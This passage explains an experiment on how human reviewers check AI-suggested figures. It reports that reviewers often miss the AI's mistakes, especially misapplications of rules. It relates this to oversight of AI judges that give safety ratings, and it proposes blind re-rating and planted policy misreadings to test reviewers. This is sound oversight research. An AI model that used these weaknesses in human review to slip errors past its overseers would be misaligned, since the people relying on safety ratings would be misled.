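The researchers also randomly assigned people to different versions of the task. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's supposed mistakes but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

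People with a more negative attitude to AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, so the attitudes may not have caused the difference. Still, a company that recruits AI enthusiasts as reviewers should probably worry that they will miss more mistakes.

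The experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggestion, so it can't show that suggestions made anyone less accurate. Some of the tables may have been hard to read anyway. But the low figure for rule-based mistakes matters for safety ratings, because a reviewer of an AI judge mainly needs to notice when it has misapplied the policy. Beck and colleagues could count the misses because experts had already established the right figures, whereas a disputed safety rating may have no established answer to compare with.

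A company could reduce the problem by having some people rate a sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels, then examining the cases where their ratings differ from the judge's. It could also plant labels based on deliberate misreadings of the policy among the judge's labels. If reviewers catch planted typing errors but miss the misreadings, their approval of the remaining labels is weak evidence that the judge applied the policy correctly.
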